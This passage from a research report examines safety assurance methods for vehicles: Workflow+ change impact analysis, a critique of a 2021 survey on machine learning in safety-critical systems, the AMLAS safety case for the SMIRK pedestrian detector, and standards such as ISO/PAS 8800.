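1. An engineer adds the new behaviour to the item definition.
2. A query follows the links to the processes that used the item definition, including hazard identification.
3. It flags the outputs of those processes. H2, braking without a command, needs attention because a command can now come from the camera as well as the pedal.
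4. It flags the reviews of those outputs and the claims that depend on them, including the claim that no hazard is missing.
5. Engineers repeat the affected work, starting with the flagged processes, and record new results.

If the query misses the link to H2, the old review still reads "true" and the argument still appears to hold, so nobody considers what happens if the camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and the car brakes hard on a motorway. A false alarm is less dangerous, but if the query also flags an unrelated test of the door locks, engineers waste time repeating it. With frequent updates and many variants, that waste could make the method impractical. In their slides, Annable and colleagues call avoiding missed impacts crucial and avoiding false alarms essential for efficiency, and they rely on detailed links for both.

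Paige and colleagues wrote some of their early, crude queries in Epsilon's EOL, and warned that a cautious query on a large model could flag a very large part of the assurance case. They suggested that contracts could narrow the search by recording exactly which inputs a process depends on. In their example, the contract for hazard identification refers to the function's behaviour but not to its operating environment. A query that relied only on this contract would flag less of the assurance case, but it would miss any hazard that depended on the environment. The impacts the analysis can find therefore depend on the experts who write the contracts.

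### Experience with carmakers and the tool

The evidence that Workflow+ helps comes largely from its developers and their industrial partners. In the conference tutorial *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, Annable, Askarpour and colleagues report using it to analyse safety-critical components of autonomous vehicles and to model parts of ISO 26262. Their partners said it could represent their ad hoc safety processes systematically and made changes easier to trace. This is encouraging, but the partners were not independent of the project, and the tutorial gives no measurements. The 2022 paper on generating assurance cases also evaluates Workflow+ in practice, though Annable and colleagues describe that evaluation as "initial".

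Change impact analysis would allow a more demanding test. Researchers could make known changes to a vehicle model and have engineers list the effects with and without Workflow+. They could then count the missed impacts, the false alarms and the hours spent building the model.

Chiang (2021) presented an editor for Workflow+ in a McMaster master's thesis, and the 2023 paper describes building tools on Eclipse, a software development platform, during a project with a large carmaker. McSCert's *WorkFlowPlus* documents an editor in which a user places processes and data on a canvas, connects them as inputs and outputs, and then adds constraints and arguments in a separate layer. The user also marks each constraint as syntactic or semantic. The editor is meant to check the syntactic ones automatically and leave the semantic ones to people.

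The industrial work also revealed problems that software could not easily fix. Paige and colleagues found several cases in which domain experts and Workflow+ users had understood the same model differently and noticed only when they discussed it. The plan is supposed to hold the experts' knowledge, so if they approve a model that they have misread, a program will check every later record against the wrong rules. People also vary in how they carry out even routine work, so a single process model may not describe what every team does. The lack of contracts also emerged as a limitation during an industrial project.

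### Unfinished parts of the framework

By May 2024, Annable and colleagues were "not quite there yet" with over-the-air updates. Their slides list support for product families among the features they were still adding. Versions of a car share much of their safety argument, so engineers need to reuse the common parts and know which versions a change affects. Without this support, they would have to copy the shared parts and maintain every copy.

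Another was a way to package data. Impact analysis works best when the model stores information in small pieces, but engineers also need to group those pieces into documents and assign them to physical components, some of which come from suppliers. To update a supplier's brake sensor, for example, engineers need a record of which data belong to it.

The team was also working on semi-automatic argument generation. The 2022 paper had shown how to obtain arguments from constraints, but experts could still build metamodels in many ways. More uniform metamodels would let software construct and combine more of the argument.

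The largest gap in Workflow+ was that it had no fixed method for joining its local arguments about individual processes, such as hazard identification or testing, into a top-level claim that the whole car is safe. Annable and colleagues were considering the Overarching Properties, a set of three general conditions for approving a system, and cite work on them by C. Michael Holloway of NASA. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people need from the system. Correctness means that the finished system behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm.

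For the brakes, hazard identification would mainly support intent, because a specification that doesn't account for a hazard defines the wrong behaviour. Tests of the controller would support correctness. If the controller also contained a leftover diagnostic mode that could release the brakes, the team would have to address it under innocuity. The three properties would give each local argument a place in the overall case, but engineers would still have to justify why their reviews and tests are enough to establish each property.

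## Machine-learning components and the limits of existing assurance

Workflow+ compares a record of safety work with a plan that draws on standards such as ISO 26262. These standards assume that engineers can state in advance what each part of the software should do. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no such statement for much of what it does. In a 2021 literature survey, Paige and four McMaster colleagues examined how researchers were handling this problem.

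### Why learned components strain the standards

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, argue that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 10218, a standard for robots, is adequate for systems that depend so heavily on data, because developers do not build such systems from requirements, traceable designs or functional needs. An engineer can trace a conventional brake controller's rule "release the brakes when the pedal is up" to particular lines of code, but no line of code in a pedestrian detector defines a pedestrian. The detector has millions of numerical settings that training has adjusted until its answers are mostly right.

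Askarpour and colleagues list several ways in which this can go wrong:

- The training data may be too few, invalid or unrepresentative, for example if they contain no children.
- Conditions may drift away from the training data, which is called distribution shift. A detector trained in summer may meet people in heavy winter coats.
- Developers may select the wrong features, meaning the properties of the data that the model uses.
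- The model may overfit, which means that it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

In all of these cases the hardware and code can work without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as intended but not well enough. ISO 21448 was still a draft when the survey appeared.

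### The 2021 survey

Askarpour and colleagues suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were studying whether the results were safe. To check, they counted papers published from 2015 to 2020 in 16 journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning. They searched for titles containing both a word such as "safety" or "risk" and a machine-learning term, read further to confirm relevance, and added some papers they already knew. They found 140 papers, some of which belonged to more than one category.

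| Research community | Machine learning in safety-critical designs | Safety of systems that contain machine learning | Machine learning as a safety-analysis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| Sum of the rows | 41 | 41 | 76 |
| Totals given in the text | 38 | 36 | 74 |

Askarpour and colleagues found little of the gap they had expected between designing with machine learning and studying its safety. They thought this "too good to be true" and added two transport conferences. They found no paper in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium on the safety of systems containing machine learning, and only a couple at the other conference. They concluded that their hypothesis would have been true before 2020, that research on such systems was now getting proper attention in many fields, and that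 the car industry was a worrying exception.

The evidence for this is thin. The authors chose the venues by hand, and the number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to how safe the products are. The community figures do not add up to the totals in the text. The text also says that safety research drew more papers than design, although it counts 36 on safety and 38 on design. Oddly, the papers included two on "safe screening", a statistical technique in which "safe" means that discarding a variable cannot change the answer, and one on car insurance. These errors are large enough to make a difference of two papers meaningless.

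The transport result is harder to dismiss, although the comparison is uneven. The search at those two conferences used only machine-learning terms, on the grounds that safety was implicit. That would inflate the number of design papers, but it should also have found more safety papers, and there were almost no safety papers in the results. Car-safety researchers may have published elsewhere, however.

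### Building a safety case for a pedestrian detector

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a York method for building a safety case for a single learned component. Its first version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), appeared nine months before the survey. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. Paige had no part in AMLAS, though Hawkins and Habli had worked with him on the weaving method. AMLAS also uses GSN argument patterns with blanks, and each of its six stages produces the documents and results that fill them.

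Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector. Borg and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then rejects images that do not resemble the training data. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first independent team to apply AMLAS in full, although the developers of AMLAS gave them a workshop.

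The work begins with scoping, because a detector's safety depends on the system it is part of and where it operates. SMIRK is for rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something else, which the driver cannot counteract. The claim in the AMLAS pattern for this stage is that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, with the explicit assumption that engineers have identified the right requirements.

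Stage two turns the hazards into measurable requirements. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on how a careful human driver performs. Engineers would then allow for how many signs the car passes and how many video frames show each one. Borg and colleagues instead took their requirement of 93% accuracy within 80 metres from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then confirmed that SMIRK could meet it. A reviewer can therefore trace the figure to the guidance, but not to an accepted level of risk.

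The third stage concerns data, which partly take the place of a specification. The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenarios using eight human figures, and 100 more using shapes such as cones and spheres. They kept the figures in separate sets, so developers trained the detector on two men and one woman, while a child, a construction worker and a businesswoman appeared only in the final verification images.

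In stage four the developers trained the model and tested it themselves. On its own, the detector made false detections in 0.42% of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%. The safety cage reduced this to 0.012%.

For the fifth stage, verification, engineers who had not worked on the model tested it on 208,884 new images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
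| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row shows that SMIRK with the safety cage had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences. That exceeds the 1% allowed by the written requirement and contradicts Borg and colleagues' report that SMIRK met every requirement. The test allowed 3%.

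The cage prevented 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, 2,546 of them in images of the construction worker. The published figures imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in more than 8% of images within 50 metres, although its average met the 7% limit. SMIRK was also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

Deployment, the last stage, tests the component inside the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the worst of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. For a real product, AMLAS also requires monitoring after release, because changes to the road may invalidate the earlier tests.

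Even for this narrow task, AMLAS required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their simulated roads contained almost no objects besides those they had placed there, so the detector never had to tell a person from a signpost or a deer. Paterson and colleagues list three unresolved problems: how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and keep the evidence valid once the product is in use.

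### What Workflow+ could check

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the SMIRK team had recorded its work in Workflow+. Its constraints on the record could include these:

| Constraint | Who checks it | Likely result for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Every planned test has a result, a review and a pass | A program, once people have done the reviews | Satisfied |
| No human figure appears in both the training and verification images | A program | Satisfied |
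| Every test uses the limit stated in its requirement | A program | Violated (1% against 3%) |
| The verification images represent the road | A reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

The constraint on passed tests would hold even though one test used the wrong limit. A program could catch that mistake immediately, but only if the experts had thought to include the third constraint in the plan. A constraint that applied each limit to every human figure would have flagged the construction worker.

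The final constraint is different because the record contains the images but not the road. A reviewer can compare the images with a list of road conditions or with accident data. Borg and colleagues used accident data and found that adult men made up 57% of pedestrians killed in Sweden and 50% of their data. Neither comparison shows whether the list omits something that matters, such as a person carrying a ladder. Workflow+ would accept a mistaken "true" here, as it would in the hazard review for the brakes. More tests from the same simulator would not help because they would share its omissions.

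### Standards since 2021

Carmakers now have a specification for AI components, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions in AI components and extends ISO 21448 to components that work as built but perform inadequately. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which supports the survey's criticism. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), the York researchers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a similar view of safety engineering in general, arguing that established methods remain valid but need additions for learned perception and decision-making.

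ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements. Its specification instead offers principles from which each project builds its own assurance argument. This gives carmakers flexibility, but reviewers must then work out how to judge a one-off argument, which is the problem Chowdhury's criteria address.

Later work has tested the specification on particular systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it with ISO 26262 to a component that estimates a battery's charge. Those two documents are enough for a system without complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector would also need ISO 21448. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. No one has done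 this for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions. Without such a target, a team may borrow a figure from elsewhere, as SMIRK's did with its 93%. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the hazard of delayed steering for large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

ISO already plans to revise the specification. In October 2026 it registered the first part of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full International Standards. This part will cover definitions and concepts. The German standards body DIN lists two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, on which work began in June 2026. The metrics report may help with the first of AMLAS's unresolved issues.

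### Safety cases for other AI systems

AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues set generative AI aside. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, deal with generative systems and AI agents as well. Paige was not an author. They give three reasons why traditional safety cases are insufficient for such systems:

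- Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard from the design.
- There may be no agreed right answer to test against. SMIRK's simulator knows where each pedestrian is, but an AI system that assesses bids for government contracts, Lee and colleagues' case study, has no equivalent.
- An outside supplier may update the model without telling the system's owner. In Workflow+, change impact analysis starts when an engineer records a change, so an unannounced update would never trigger it.

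Lee and colleagues respond with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, along with reusable templates. For instance, where there is no right answer, a team might argue that the AI system is no worse than the process it replaces. This gives the team something to measure, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody may ever have formally certified the older process. If human assessors regularly overlooked a certain kind of fraud, an AI system that overlooked it just as often would still meet this standard.

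### Paige's public statements on AI

A general web search found no interview, article or talk in which Paige gives a personal view on AI, though he may have discussed the subject elsewhere, including in his recent papers. The closest substitute is the 2021 survey, which presents the shared view of its five authors. They describe "an uneasy feeling" about the rapid adoption of machine learning in safety-critical systems but take no position on frontier AI or alignment.
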